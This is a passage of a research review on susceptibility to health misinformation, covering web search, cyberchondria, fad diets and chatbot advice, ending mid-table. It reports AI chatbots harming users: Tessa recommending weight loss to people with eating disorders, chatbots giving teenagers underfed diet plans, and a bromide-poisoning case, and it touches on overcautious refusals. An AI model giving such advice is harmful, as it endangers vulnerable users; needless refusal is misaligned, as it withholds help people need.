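In Cheng and Nishikawa's survey of 1,488 Japanese adults, health literacy reduced belief in false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines but had no direct effect on belief in conspiracies (described in Alabri, 2026, *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*). Motivation helps to explain this limit, because someone who wants a claim to be true can use good reading skills to find support for it.

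### Is literacy the cause?

People with low health literacy also tend to be older and to have less schooling and money, and some are less fluent in the language of the test. Any of these could explain why they believe more false claims. Someone who reads English poorly will do badly on an English test and may also have fewer good sources to compare. Most of the studies are cross-sectional, meaning they measure everything at one time, so they cannot show what came first. Distrust could even come first, since people who avoid doctors get less practice with medical forms and labels.

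Among the Medicare patients in the mortality studies, those with poor literacy had a death rate 52% higher in the analysis that adjusted for illness, physical functioning and lifestyle, but 27% higher in an analysis that adjusted for cognitive functioning. Some of the apparent effect of poor literacy may therefore come from declining memory and attention.

Adjusting for education can also hide some of the effect of literacy, because schools teach people to read and handle numbers. Berkman and colleagues warn that many studies may underestimate the effect for this reason. Scherer's coefficients for literacy, which are adjusted for education, could therefore be too low. They could also be too high if they partly reflect something else, such as general cognitive ability.

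Older Americans have lower health literacy on average, yet the older participants in Scherer's study believed fewer false posts. Much of that difference disappeared after adjustment for other traits, and elderly people who join online survey panels are probably more literate than most people their age. Even so, the result is not what one would expect if low literacy were the main cause of believing false claims. Long experience of illness and doctors may make up for some of what older people lack in reading skill.

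Randomised trials of teaching health literacy would give better evidence. *Effects of two-week e-learning on eHealth literacy* describes one with Japanese internet users, so such trials are feasible. To test whether low health literacy makes people believe false information, a trial would need to measure which true and false claims people believe some months after the course. Self-ratings would not be enough, because a course could make people more confident without making them better at judging claims.

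Even a successful course might not change beliefs much. If Scherer's coefficients were accurate and entirely causal, raising someone's literacy by one standard deviation would reduce their belief in false posts by only 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations. Most courses would probably raise literacy by less than one standard deviation.

### People who overrate their skill

A person's skill at spotting errors matters, but so does their calibration, meaning how well their confidence in an answer matches the chance that it is right. Imagine two people of average health literacy who each receive 20 wrong answers from a chatbot and spot ten of them. One has vague doubts about six of the other ten and asks a pharmacist, who corrects all six. The other feels sure and asks about only one. The first is left with four wrong answers and the second with nine.

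People who read poorly can still be very confident about finding health information online. In *Internet Usage by Low-Literacy Adults Seeking Health Information*, Birru, Monaco and colleagues (2004) studied eight adults who read at a third- to eighth-grade level, roughly that of children aged 8 to 14. According to Diviani and colleagues, seven of them found it "very easy" to locate trustworthy health information online. Eight people are too few to show how common this confidence is.

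Larger studies also suggest that confidence offers little protection. Alabri reports that Krishna and colleagues found that higher self-rated eHealth literacy was not linked to fewer false beliefs after exposure to misinformation. Xie and Zhang found that people who rated themselves more highly were worse at telling AI-written health misinformation from human-written misinformation. This second result is limited evidence about belief, because someone can fail to recognise AI writing and still not believe it.

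Alabri interprets these results as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. Some of that overestimation is arithmetic, because the lowest scorers on a test can hardly rate themselves lower than they scored. If self-ratings follow skill only loosely, these people will overrate themselves on average. High eHEALS scorers also include both skilled and overconfident people, whose results may cancel out. To separate the two groups, researchers need to test people, ask them to rate their own skill, and check whether those who overrate themselves believe more false claims than equally skilled people who don't.

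People who are skilled at judging health information may be harder to correct when they are wrong. In a survey of 693 Chinese adults by Hu and colleagues, which Alabri also describes, people with higher media literacy were better at judging whether health information was credible, but they also relied more on false information after a valid correction. Possibly, people who are usually right become attached to their first judgement. If the same happens with chatbot advice, a pharmacist's correction will help some skilled, confident users less than it helped user B.

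## What does research on searching the web for health information show?

People searched the web for symptoms and treatments for two decades before they could ask a chatbot, so researchers have had much longer to study how searching goes wrong. They have found that wrong results can leave people worse informed than no results, and that searching frightens some people into searching more. Some of this probably applies to chatbots too, but a wrong answer could be either more dangerous or easier to catch in a conversation than in a page of links.

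### How wrong results change decisions

Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with a rare cancer, died in 2016 at the age of 21. After standard treatments failed, his family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on an experimental therapy at a hospital he had found through the search engine Baidu. He later learned from a friend using Google outside China that there was no scientific evidence for it. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) retell his case in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* and then test how easily search results mislead people about treatments.

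Researchers asked 60 students at a Canadian university to judge ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. The students could answer that a treatment helps, that it does not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from medical trials. They chose five treatments that help and five that do not, so "inconclusive" was always wrong. Each student judged two treatments unaided. For the other eight, students saw a mock page of ten search results, with either eight right and two wrong or the reverse. They could open the results but not run another search.

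| What the students saw | Correct answers | Answers opposite to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong results | 23% | 38% |
| No results | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly right results | 65% | 10% |

Unaided students were right only a little more often than the third of the time expected from choosing at random among three answers. Mostly wrong search results lowered their accuracy to well below a third, even though every page had a right result in the top three.

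For a useless treatment, a real search page could be about as misleading as the ones in the experiment. Pogacar and colleagues cite White and Hassan, who found that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results on medical treatments reported that the treatment helped, and 7% that it did not. Even without search results, the students leaned toward believing that treatments help. They called a useless treatment helpful 27% of the time, and a helpful one useless 13% of the time. Six of the 12 students who judged cinnamon without search results correctly said that it does not help diabetes, but none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results did.

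Knowing about a treatment only partly protected students from wrong search results. After seeing mostly wrong results, students who said they knew a treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Students who saw no results were right 43% of the time. Those who said they knew more also gave the opposite of the correct answer more often, because those who knew less were more likely to answer "inconclusive". A person who knows a little about a remedy may therefore be more likely to act on a wrong answer than someone who knows nothing and stays undecided.

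The students were only pretending to have a question, and the answer had no consequences for them. A patient might read more carefully, but one who has run out of standard treatments, as Wei had, also has a much stronger reason to hope the answer is that the treatment helps.

### From a headache to a brain tumour

Searching for a symptom carries a different risk from searching for a cure, namely cyberchondria, which White and Horvitz (2009) define as an unfounded rise in concern about common symptoms after reading about them on the web. In *Cyberchondria*, they counted how often web pages linked symptoms to different causes. In the top ten results for "headache", brain tumours made up 26% of all mentions of tension, caffeine withdrawal and brain tumours as causes. In a large random sample of web pages, the figure was 3%. The chance of developing a brain tumour in a given year is about one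 in 10,000.

White and Horvitz then examined 11,158 search sessions in which people had entered a common symptom. In 5.3% of them, the person went on to search for a serious illness or used more alarming words, and in 7.4% they moved to a harmless explanation. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because their software recognised only a limited list of illnesses. When they read a sample of the remaining sessions, they found enough missed cases to raise the 5.3% figure to about 33%. However, some of those people had named the serious illness before the symptom or together with it, so the search results can't have suggested it to them.

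Some people seem more prone than others to move to searches about serious illness. Of 700 users whose searches moved to either a serious illness or a harmless explanation, only 21 did both in different sessions. The 700 averaged about two such sessions each, so chance alone would probably have produced many more users who did both. But one lasting worry about one symptom could produce the same pattern, and search logs don't show whether a user was afraid or curious.

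The problem also affects people who don't think of themselves as anxious. White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees. Only 3.5% considered themselves hypochondriacs, but 39% had at some point worried, based on their own symptoms, about a serious condition they did not have.

### Why reassurance does not last

Researchers now usually don't count a single alarming search as "cyberchondria". *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* defines it as excessive or repeated searching that comes with distress and continues despite its bad effects. It cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety (persistent worry about being or becoming ill), so the two are closely related but not the same. Vasiliu and Ciobanu (2025), in *Diagnosis and therapeutic challenges in the exploration of cyberchondria*,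 note that researchers have not agreed on a definition and that no current classification of mental disorders includes cyberchondria.

Most of the evidence is correlational. In the review *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life*, 61% of studies reported a significant link between cyberchondria and anxiety, and fewer found links with depression and poor sleep. Anxious people search more, and searching can make people anxious, so we would expect a correlation whichever comes first.

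The usual account is that health anxiety and searching reinforce each other. Someone notices a flutter in the chest, searches, finds a harmless explanation and feels better. The relief soon fades, and they search again because it helped last time. Sooner or later they come across something frightening, which gives them a new reason to search. *A Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbot (Otis) for Health Anxiety Management* explains that even good news doesn't end this cycle, because a person who always seeks reassurance never finds out that they could have coped with the fear without it.

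*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), which argues that overcautious medical answers from LLMs do harm, cites a study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues. People with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved.

### A source that reassures on demand

A chatbot could weaken this loop by giving calmer answers, or strengthen it by making reassurance available at any hour. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria. The available evidence is mainly people's own accounts, which conflict.

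Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Those prone to health anxiety often said that web searches had frightened them and that AI calmed them down. One said, "I stopped imagining the worst." Others, who tended to put off seeing doctors, said that AI had persuaded them to go. If these accounts are typical, chatbots correct both excessive worry and undue delay. But people who feel calmer are not necessarily judging their symptoms better, and Ding and Wang could not check from the interviews whether the reassurance was right.

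*Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, recruited mainly through Instagram. The 519 who had used AI before a medical visit tended to agree that it had increased their anxiety, averaging 3.75 on a five-point scale. People who trusted AI more reported a smaller increase. Perhaps they are more easily reassured by it, or perhaps frightening answers make people trust it less.

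However, 28% of the same 519 people had skipped a medical visit because AI suggested they did not need it, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to have done so. Among people who gave a definite answer, 49% of men and 23% of women had skipped a visit, while women reported a larger rise in anxiety. The survey did not establish whether anyone had needed the visit. Still, the users whom AI reassures most easily are probably not the ones who complain that it frightens them, and false reassurance can do them more physical harm than a false alarm.

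*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is a first-person account of this risk. Its author, who has panic attacks, moved over three years from relying mainly on search engines to asking ChatGPT for explanations and reassurance, which often helped with milder symptoms. Once, ChatGPT attributed the author's state to sedating medication, darkness and anxiety about travel, then fitted new details into the same explanation. It may well have been correct, but panic and heart disease can both cause chest pain, and an explanation that accommodates every new symptom would sound just as convincing if the next one came from the heart. A person interviewed for the study warned that anyone recommending this kind of support more widely should first consider age, existing illness and the risk of heart disease.

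Asking repeatedly also raises the chance of getting a wrong answer, because models can answer the same question differently each time. If one answer in ten is wrong advice that a symptom can wait, and the errors are independent, someone who asks in five separate conversations has a 41% chance of getting that advice at least once. A person who dreads hospitals may then stop asking, while a person with severe health anxiety may keep going until an answer frightens them.

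### Prior belief and distrust of doctors

People's existing beliefs affect what they search for and what they accept. White and Horvitz give the example of a session that moves from "headache" to "headache tumor" and then "brain tumor treatment". By the second search, the person is asking for pages about tumours and will get them. A chatbot user can also ask a question that assumes a fear is justified, and the model may answer as if it were.

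Once people have made up their minds, search results are less likely to change them. In work summarised by Pogacar and colleagues, White asked participants what they believed before they searched and found those beliefs hard to shift. Pogacar and colleagues deliberately did not ask, because students who had stated a belief would have to admit to the experimenter that they were wrong in order to change it. This may partly explain why their students were so easy to sway. These results suggest that wrong advice is most dangerous to people who have no firm view, or whose firm view it confirms. For example, advice to take more cinnamon would easily persuade a diabetic who is already sure that it works.

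In general, people who trust AI more seem to trust doctors more too. Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people and found that those who rated AI's explanations more highly trusted doctors more (a correlation of 0.49). In the Polish survey, half of those who used AI for health had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations after using it, but none of the 1,044 respondents said they would trust AI more than a doctor if the two disagreed. Distrust of doctors does seem to help push people with severe health anxiety towards chatbots, though. According to studies cited by White and Horvitz, they often doubt their doctor's diagnosis and find a doctor's reassurance unconvincing.

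These results are less reassuring than they look. Ding and Wang surveyed only people who had seen a doctor or other health professional in the past six months, so they missed many people who avoid doctors. The Polish question covers only cases in which a doctor gives an opinion. Someone who prefers doctors to AI can still stay at home because a chatbot described the problem as minor, acting on the AI's advice alone.

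### Do keen online searchers trust chatbots more?

If people who search online for health information more also trust chatbots more, the heaviest users would be the least guarded. Alzghaibi, Mughal and colleagues (2026) appear to find this in *Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots*. They surveyed 322 Saudi adults with high blood pressure about the chatbot in Sehhaty, the government's health app. People who searched online more scored higher on a scale of "chatbot safety and trust", though the effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.19).

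However, the scale seems to measure something closer to doubt than to trust. One of its three remaining statements is that the chatbot is not safe compared with a human doctor, another is that it lacks a doctor's power to decide, and the third is that it is safe but the user has to talk to a doctor. The researchers had dropped the only statement that endorsed relying on it for a diagnosis, because it fitted poorly with the others. The reported average score matches the raw answers, so they apparently did not reverse the negative statements. People who thought the health ministry's self-assessment tools were reliable scored lower on the scale, which also makes more sense if a high score means doubt. Alzghaibi and colleagues write in their conclusion that active, independent users of digital health information trust chatbots less. The study is therefore poor evidence that keen searchers are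 more trusting, and may be evidence of the opposite.

The Polish survey supports the idea better. Trust in AI rose with digital skill and fell steeply with age, from an average of 4.2 out of 5 among AI health users aged 25 to 34 to 1.8 among those aged 65 and over. The oldest group had only 33 people, and older people who answer a survey on Instagram are unusual, although one might expect them to be more comfortable with technology than their peers. Alzghaibi and colleagues also describe a survey by Wu and colleagues of 888 people with chronic conditions, who were mostly older, female and less digitally active. Most did not trust chatbots to give an accurate diagnosis, but even in that group, people who already searched for health information online were more likely to expect to use one.

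In a Finnish study by Kauttonen and colleagues, people with better IT skills were more hesitant about chatbots. In Poland, more skilled people appeared to trust chatbots more, but age may explain much of this, since younger people tend to be both more skilled and more trusting. Older patients are already protected somewhat because they use chatbots less, and their doubts about chatbots add to that protection.

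Some patients already use chatbots to check other sources. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026) surveyed 475 Saudis with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited through online support groups. About 55% said they used a chatbot to verify health information they had seen online, and 45% said they trusted its medical information. Checking with a chatbot can catch a crude rumour, but it is less reliable than asking a pharmacist, because models are trained partly on web text and may repeat mistakes that are common there.

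### From ten links to one answer

Pogacar and colleagues' main result should carry over to chatbots. Their students mostly knew little about the treatments and tended to follow whatever the search results favoured, and people are likely to treat a chatbot's answer the same way. Hoping that a treatment works and, for anxious people, returning for brief relief are also human tendencies, so they should persist when people use chatbots instead.

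The effects may well differ in size for chatbots. If the students' figures held, chatbot users would be right more often than unaided people as long as 48% of the answers they received were right. About 63% of the answers would have to be right for users to also decide the opposite of the truth less often. Chatbots probably do better than that on well-studied treatments, so on average they would help. But anyone who received a wrong answer would still be nearly twice as likely as an unaided person to decide the opposite of the truth.

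Those wrong answers could be more persuasive as a single fluent response from a chatbot than they were on the students' search pages. Even the worst pages in the experiment had two results that contradicted the rest, while a chatbot user may see no disagreement. Students who reached the right answer had also opened more results (3.7 on average) than those who decided the opposite of the truth (3.0). A right answer could be more persuasive from a chatbot for the same reason. Only 38% of students gave the right answer about cinnamon even when eight of the ten results were right, and a plain "no" might have convinced more of them.

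Chatbots also make it harder to judge where a claim comes from. A search page shows that one link leads to a hospital and another to a shop selling the cure. But many people ignore such clues. White and Horvitz cite a survey in which 75% of Americans who looked for health information online did not check key signs of quality such as its source and date. In another study they cite, people said that a site's credibility mattered to them but largely ignored the source when they searched. Careful readers, who do use these clues, therefore probably lose the most when they switch to chatbots. Less careful readers may also lose something if chatbots make them less cautious. Ding and Wang's respondents rated their trust in chatbots at an average of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for search engines and 3.82 for doctors.

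The clearest advantage of a chatbot over a search engine is that it can ask questions. White and Horvitz note that short searches leave out details a doctor would want, such as a patient's age and the kind of pain. They cite figures showing that about 0.3% of men aged 35 to 44 have a first major cardiovascular event in a given year, compared with 7.4% of men aged 85 to 94. Yet men in both groups might type "chest pain" and get the same page. A chatbot that asks about age and medicines can give them different answers. This should help most with advice that is unsafe only for certain people, provided the chatbot asks and the user knows what to tell it.

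Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also respond when someone misunderstands or objects. If a user says cinnamon worked for a cousin's diabetes, a chatbot can explain that the cousin may have changed diet or started a new drug at the same time. This might change a belief that search results do not. But a chatbot that is wrong about a treatment can also answer objections, including ones that should have stopped the user from taking it.

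## Who follows fad diets, and what does that show about acting on bad advice?

Research on web searching mostly measures what people believe after reading a wrong answer. Research on diets is better evidence about acting on bad advice, because it studies people who changed what they ate. A fad diet is a popular eating plan that promises fast weight loss or health benefits the evidence doesn't support, and it usually bans certain foods or cuts calories sharply. Whether a diet is a fad can depend on who follows it. Doctors prescribe the ketogenic diet, which removes nearly all carbohydrates, to some children with epilepsy, but influencers recommend it to almost everyone.

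A person can follow wrong advice about food at the next meal, whereas to follow wrong advice about a prescription drug they would have to go through a doctor and a pharmacist. Early results can also mislead. People who stop eating carbohydrates often lose a kilogram or two of water in the first week, which looks like proof that the diet works. A vitamin deficiency or a kidney stone may take months to appear, and by then the person may not connect it with the diet.

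### Most dieters want to look better

Many people who follow restrictive diets do so to look better. In *Motivations for Restrictive Dieting and Cognitive Restraint Among Polish University Students*, about 165 respondents had ever followed one. Of these, about 85% wanted other people to find them attractive, and 82% wanted to look better in clothes. Across the whole sample, students were least likely to say they restricted food to prevent disease or thought a restrictive diet was the only way to maintain their weight. So relatively few of them seem to have dieted because of a false belief about health.

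Other people also have a strong influence. *Using Behavioural Reasoning Theory to Explore Reasons for Dietary Restriction* reports interviews with people in the UK who had orthorexic tendencies, meaning an unhealthy preoccupation with eating healthily. They got the idea of changing their diet from family and acquaintances, and then influencers, diet books and documentaries reinforced it. Online nutrition articles and health professionals also influenced them. The participants preferred to socialise with people on similar diets, so they have fewer friends who might question a chatbot's diet plan.

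*The Relationship Between Social Media Use and Disordered Eating in Young Adults*, a review of research on people aged 18 to 30, found that "fitspiration" and "thinspiration" content predicted disordered eating more consistently than other measures of social media use. These posts present fit or very thin bodies as something to aim for. *Eating Concerns Associated with Nutritional Information Obtained from Social Media*, a survey of young Saudi women, found more eating concerns among those who were more interested in diet topics. Neither result shows whether the interest in this material or the eating problems came first, and people who are already unhappy with their bodies probably look for it.

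The Polish study shows that education doesn't stop people from following restrictive diets, but because it sampled only students, it can't show whether educated people diet more or less than others. A student may know that crash diets rarely last and still start one six weeks before a wedding. Better health literacy would help such a student notice that a chatbot's plan is poor, but would do little to stop them from following it.

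### Teenagers

Teenagers have a strong motive to diet, and their bodies are still growing. Nearly 48% of those aged 16 and over had tried to lose weight in the past year, according to a study cited by KION, a Californian broadcaster. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) describes a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19. About 31% had looked online for information about healthy eating, including by asking ChatGPT, while 10.5% had asked a family doctor. A quarter wanted to be thinner, and 10.5% reported trying to control their weight in unhealthy ways, such as vomiting after meals or taking laxatives.

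Adolescents who diet often don't get the result they wanted. In Project EAT, a long-running study in Minnesota, Neumark-Sztainer and colleagues (2006) followed 2,516 adolescents for five years. Those who had used unhealthy methods such as fasting or skipping meals were about three times as likely to be overweight at the end as those who had not tried to control their weight. They were also more likely to binge and to use extreme methods such as vomiting and diet pills. The researchers adjusted for starting weight, but teenagers who were already gaining weight quickly may have been the ones who turned to fasting. The study is better evidence that these teenagers were at risk than that fasting caused the weight gain.

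### The same diet in a different body

Some diet advice is harmless or even useful for most adults and dangerous for a few.

| Advice | Who it can harm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stop eating bread, rice and pasta | Someone who injects insulin for diabetes | The usual dose can now push blood sugar dangerously low |
| Replace table salt with a potassium salt | Someone with failing kidneys | Potassium builds up in the blood and can stop the heart |
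| Eat liver every week for iron | A pregnant woman | Liver contains enough vitamin A to harm the fetus |
| Eat 1,500 calories a day | A growing teenager | The body needs more energy for growth |
| Weigh yourself and count calories | Someone recovering from anorexia | The counting can bring the illness back |

A diet that is harmless in itself can still be fatal if someone follows it instead of getting treatment. In *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival*, Johnson, Park and colleagues (2018) used an American cancer registry to compare 281 people who chose alternative medicine alone with 560 similar patients who had standard treatment. All had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. After five years, about 55% of the alternative medicine group and 78% of the standard treatment group were still alive. The death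 rate was 2.5 times as high in the alternative medicine group overall, and more than five times as high among those with breast cancer.

The people who chose alternative medicine had, on average, higher incomes, more education and fewer illnesses besides cancer than other patients. They would have looked low-risk by most of the measures covered so far. They were vulnerable because they had a treatable cancer and did not want the treatment.

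The registry did not record which alternative treatments people used, so the study cannot show the effect of any particular diet. Patients also chose their own treatment, and the two groups may have differed in ways the registry did not record. Some of the alternative medicine group may have had standard treatment later, which would make the measured survival gap too small. For prostate cancer, the researchers found no clear difference in survival. Early prostate cancer usually grows slowly, so about five years may be too short for the harm from refusing treatment to appear.

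### The man who replaced his table salt

The best-known case of harm from a chatbot's diet advice involves a man who knew more about nutrition than most people. The clinical report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old who had studied nutrition at college and had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride). He found plenty of advice on reducing sodium but little on removing chloride, so he decided to experiment on himself. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months.

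He then went to a Seattle hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, as Dolan (2025) recounts in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice*. He told the doctors about several dietary restrictions but did not mention the bromide. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about seven. He recovered with fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and went home after three weeks.

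Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common when people took bromide as a sedative. In the early 20th century it was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. The idea of using bromide as table salt is also much older than chatbots. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommends the compound for epilepsy and suggests mixing it into food in place of salt, because it tastes "very like common salt". The man would therefore have had little warning from the taste of his meals.

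Only the man knows what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. However, the man may have used different words or a different version of the model. Palat, in *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks*, reports as fact that the AI recommended sodium bromide as a salt substitute, which the evidence does not establish. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says another newspaper's headline sensationalised the case.

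ChatGPT may have told him to season his food with bromide, which would have been false and dangerous advice. Or he may have asked a chemistry question and received an accurate answer, perhaps about cleaning products, with no warning against eating them. He may also have received a warning and ignored it. The first two possibilities suggest different faults in the model, and the third suggests none. All three would have put him in the hospital, so the injury alone can't show which one happened.

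His education didn't protect him and may have increased his risk. Someone who had never studied nutrition would be unlikely to worry about chloride or look for a chemical to replace it. He resembles the students in Pogacar and colleagues' search experiment who knew something about a treatment and were more willing to commit to a wrong answer. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that screening for low scores on a health literacy test would be a poor way to find people like him.

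### Tessa

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, withdrew it on 30 May 2023 after it gave users weight-loss advice. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, had asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week. It recommended a daily limit of 2,000 calories and a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

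Many doctors would give an overweight adult much the same advice. Maxwell said it might "sound benign to the general listener", but that a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder. The advice was dangerous for the people Tessa was meant to serve, so the chatbot didn't need to work out which users were vulnerable. BBC News (2023) reported that some users said Tessa kept recommending dieting after they had told it about an eating disorder.

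The original Tessa could only choose from prewritten answers. Its designers had tested that version, and NEDA's chief executive said that 700 women had taken part in a randomised trial of it, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that let it generate new answers, so the trial of the original version could not show whether the new one was safe. Cass says the contract covered this change, while NEDA says it never heard about it and would not have approved it.

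Prewritten answers did not guarantee safety either. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder group complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Cass said this text was prewritten, and the psychologist who led Tessa's design said her team had not written it. According to The Washington Times (2023), when NEDA withdrew Tessa, its chief executive said that over 2,500 people had used it and that NEDA had first seen such weight-loss advice the day before. Few users may have received such advice, but people who want to lose weight also have little reason to complain about it.

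### How chatbots answer diet questions

In an audit published in BMJ Open, Tiller and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, on subjects where misinformation is common. They chose questions that would push the chatbots towards bad advice. One asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. Experts judged half of the answers problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The chatbots did worst on nutrition.

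These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are nearly two years old and the questions were deliberately difficult. But the effect of the questions' wording may still matter. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Dieters are more likely to ask for a meal plan than to ask whether a claim is true, so they probably ask the kind of question that chatbots handled worse.

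Bilen and colleagues tested such requests by posing as four invented 15-year-olds, an overweight boy and girl and an obese boy and girl. They gave each teenager's height and weight to five free chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a three-day weight-loss plan. On average, the chatbots' plans had 695 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's plans for the same teenagers. The study's regression figures imply averages of about 1,530 calories for the chatbots and 2,230 for the dietitian. Carbohydrates supplied 32% to 36% of the energy in the chatbots' plans, while the guidelines recommend at least 45%. Bilen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up this pattern from low-carbohydrate diets popular online.

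Part of the gap arose because the prompts asked for weight loss, which was not the dietitian's goal for every teenager. The dietitian cut about 500 calories a day for the two obese teenagers but none for the two overweight ones, because guidelines advise keeping overweight teenagers' weight steady or slowing its rise. A good adviser would have questioned the request, as the dietitian in effect did. Better guesses about users' ages would not have helped, since every prompt gave the age. The comparison rests on one dietitian's one-day menu for each teenager, and those menus contained slightly more fat than the guidelines recommend.

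Newer models have also recommended too little food. In February 2026, *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 on diets for phenylketonuria. People with this inherited disorder can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Too much of it damages the brain, but the body still needs some to grow. Of the models' 48 plans, 36 provided less phenylalanine than prescribed. Dietitians rated the plans higher when the prompt included clinical details, which patients and parents may not know to supply.

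### Chatbots and eating disorders

In tests involving eating disorders, models do better when users say that they are ill. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested three small open models, older and weaker than the leading chatbots. A clinician judged only 44.7% of a sample of 268 answers safe. When users made ordinary requests, such as what to eat today to eat well, the clinician judged about 30% of the advice unsafe for two of the models. When users with no stated illness asked for something riskier, such as a day's meals under 1,000 calories, the clinician judged about 71% of each model's advice unsafe.

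The clinician was one of the researchers and applied a strict standard, counting every full refusal as safe. This is debatable, because someone with anorexia who asks whether they can eat butter might be better off with a reassuring "yes" than no answer. Pucci and colleagues themselves report that clinicians want a balance between empathy and safety. The models also gave weaker protection to people who named less familiar eating disorders.

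The leading chatbots seem to have a milder version of the same problem. Mpathic, a company that tests models with clinicians' help, had psychologists hold long conversations with the chatbots. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), its co-founder says that many systems do fairly well when the risk is explicit, but almost all struggled with subtler signs. Mpathic found that the chatbots missed such signs in conversations about eating disorders. AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has an interest in finding faults it can help fix.

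In *Safer for Whom?* (2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues tested three newer open models on 97 real questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. In a typical question, someone close to their "UGW" (ultimate goal weight) wants to lose 20 pounds in a month. The researchers sent each question alone and with 16 short user profiles. Another model, Claude, then scored the answers for seven kinds of harm. High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models saw only the question as when they also saw a profile.

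| Detail in the user's profile | Effect on the safety score |
|---|---|
| Mentions an eating disorder | 10 to 14 points higher |
| Low body mass index (BMI) instead of high | About 15 points higher in two models, 25 in the third |
| Female instead of male | Generally less than 5 points higher |
| White instead of Black or Asian | Generally less than 5 points higher |

A clinician who rated some of the same answers agreed with Claude 74% of the time. When they disagreed, Claude was usually more lenient, so the answers were probably less safe than Claude rated them.

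Wang and colleagues think the models may be relying on a stereotype of people with eating disorders as thin, White women. This is plausible, but the comparison of body sizes doesn't fully isolate the stereotype, because the low-BMI profiles also gave a low target BMI, which is itself a warning sign and justifies some extra caution. Still, the questions were identical and came from a forum for people with eating disorders, so the high-BMI users needed careful answers too. People can starve themselves and become seriously ill without being underweight. A model that relies on thinness as a sign of an eating disorder may treat them as ordinary dieters who would benefit from eating less.

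## In experiments with chatbots, who believes and follows wrong answers?

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice better than a single case like the bromide poisoning does, because researchers know which answers are wrong and can count how many people accept them. In these experiments, laypeople have missed many errors and often acted on what chatbots told them. There is less evidence about who is most at risk, partly because few volunteers for online studies are very old or rate their health literacy as low.

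### Missing the error

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine website and had the model answer them too. Four doctors rated the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one part of the study, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers.

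| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Tendency to follow (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

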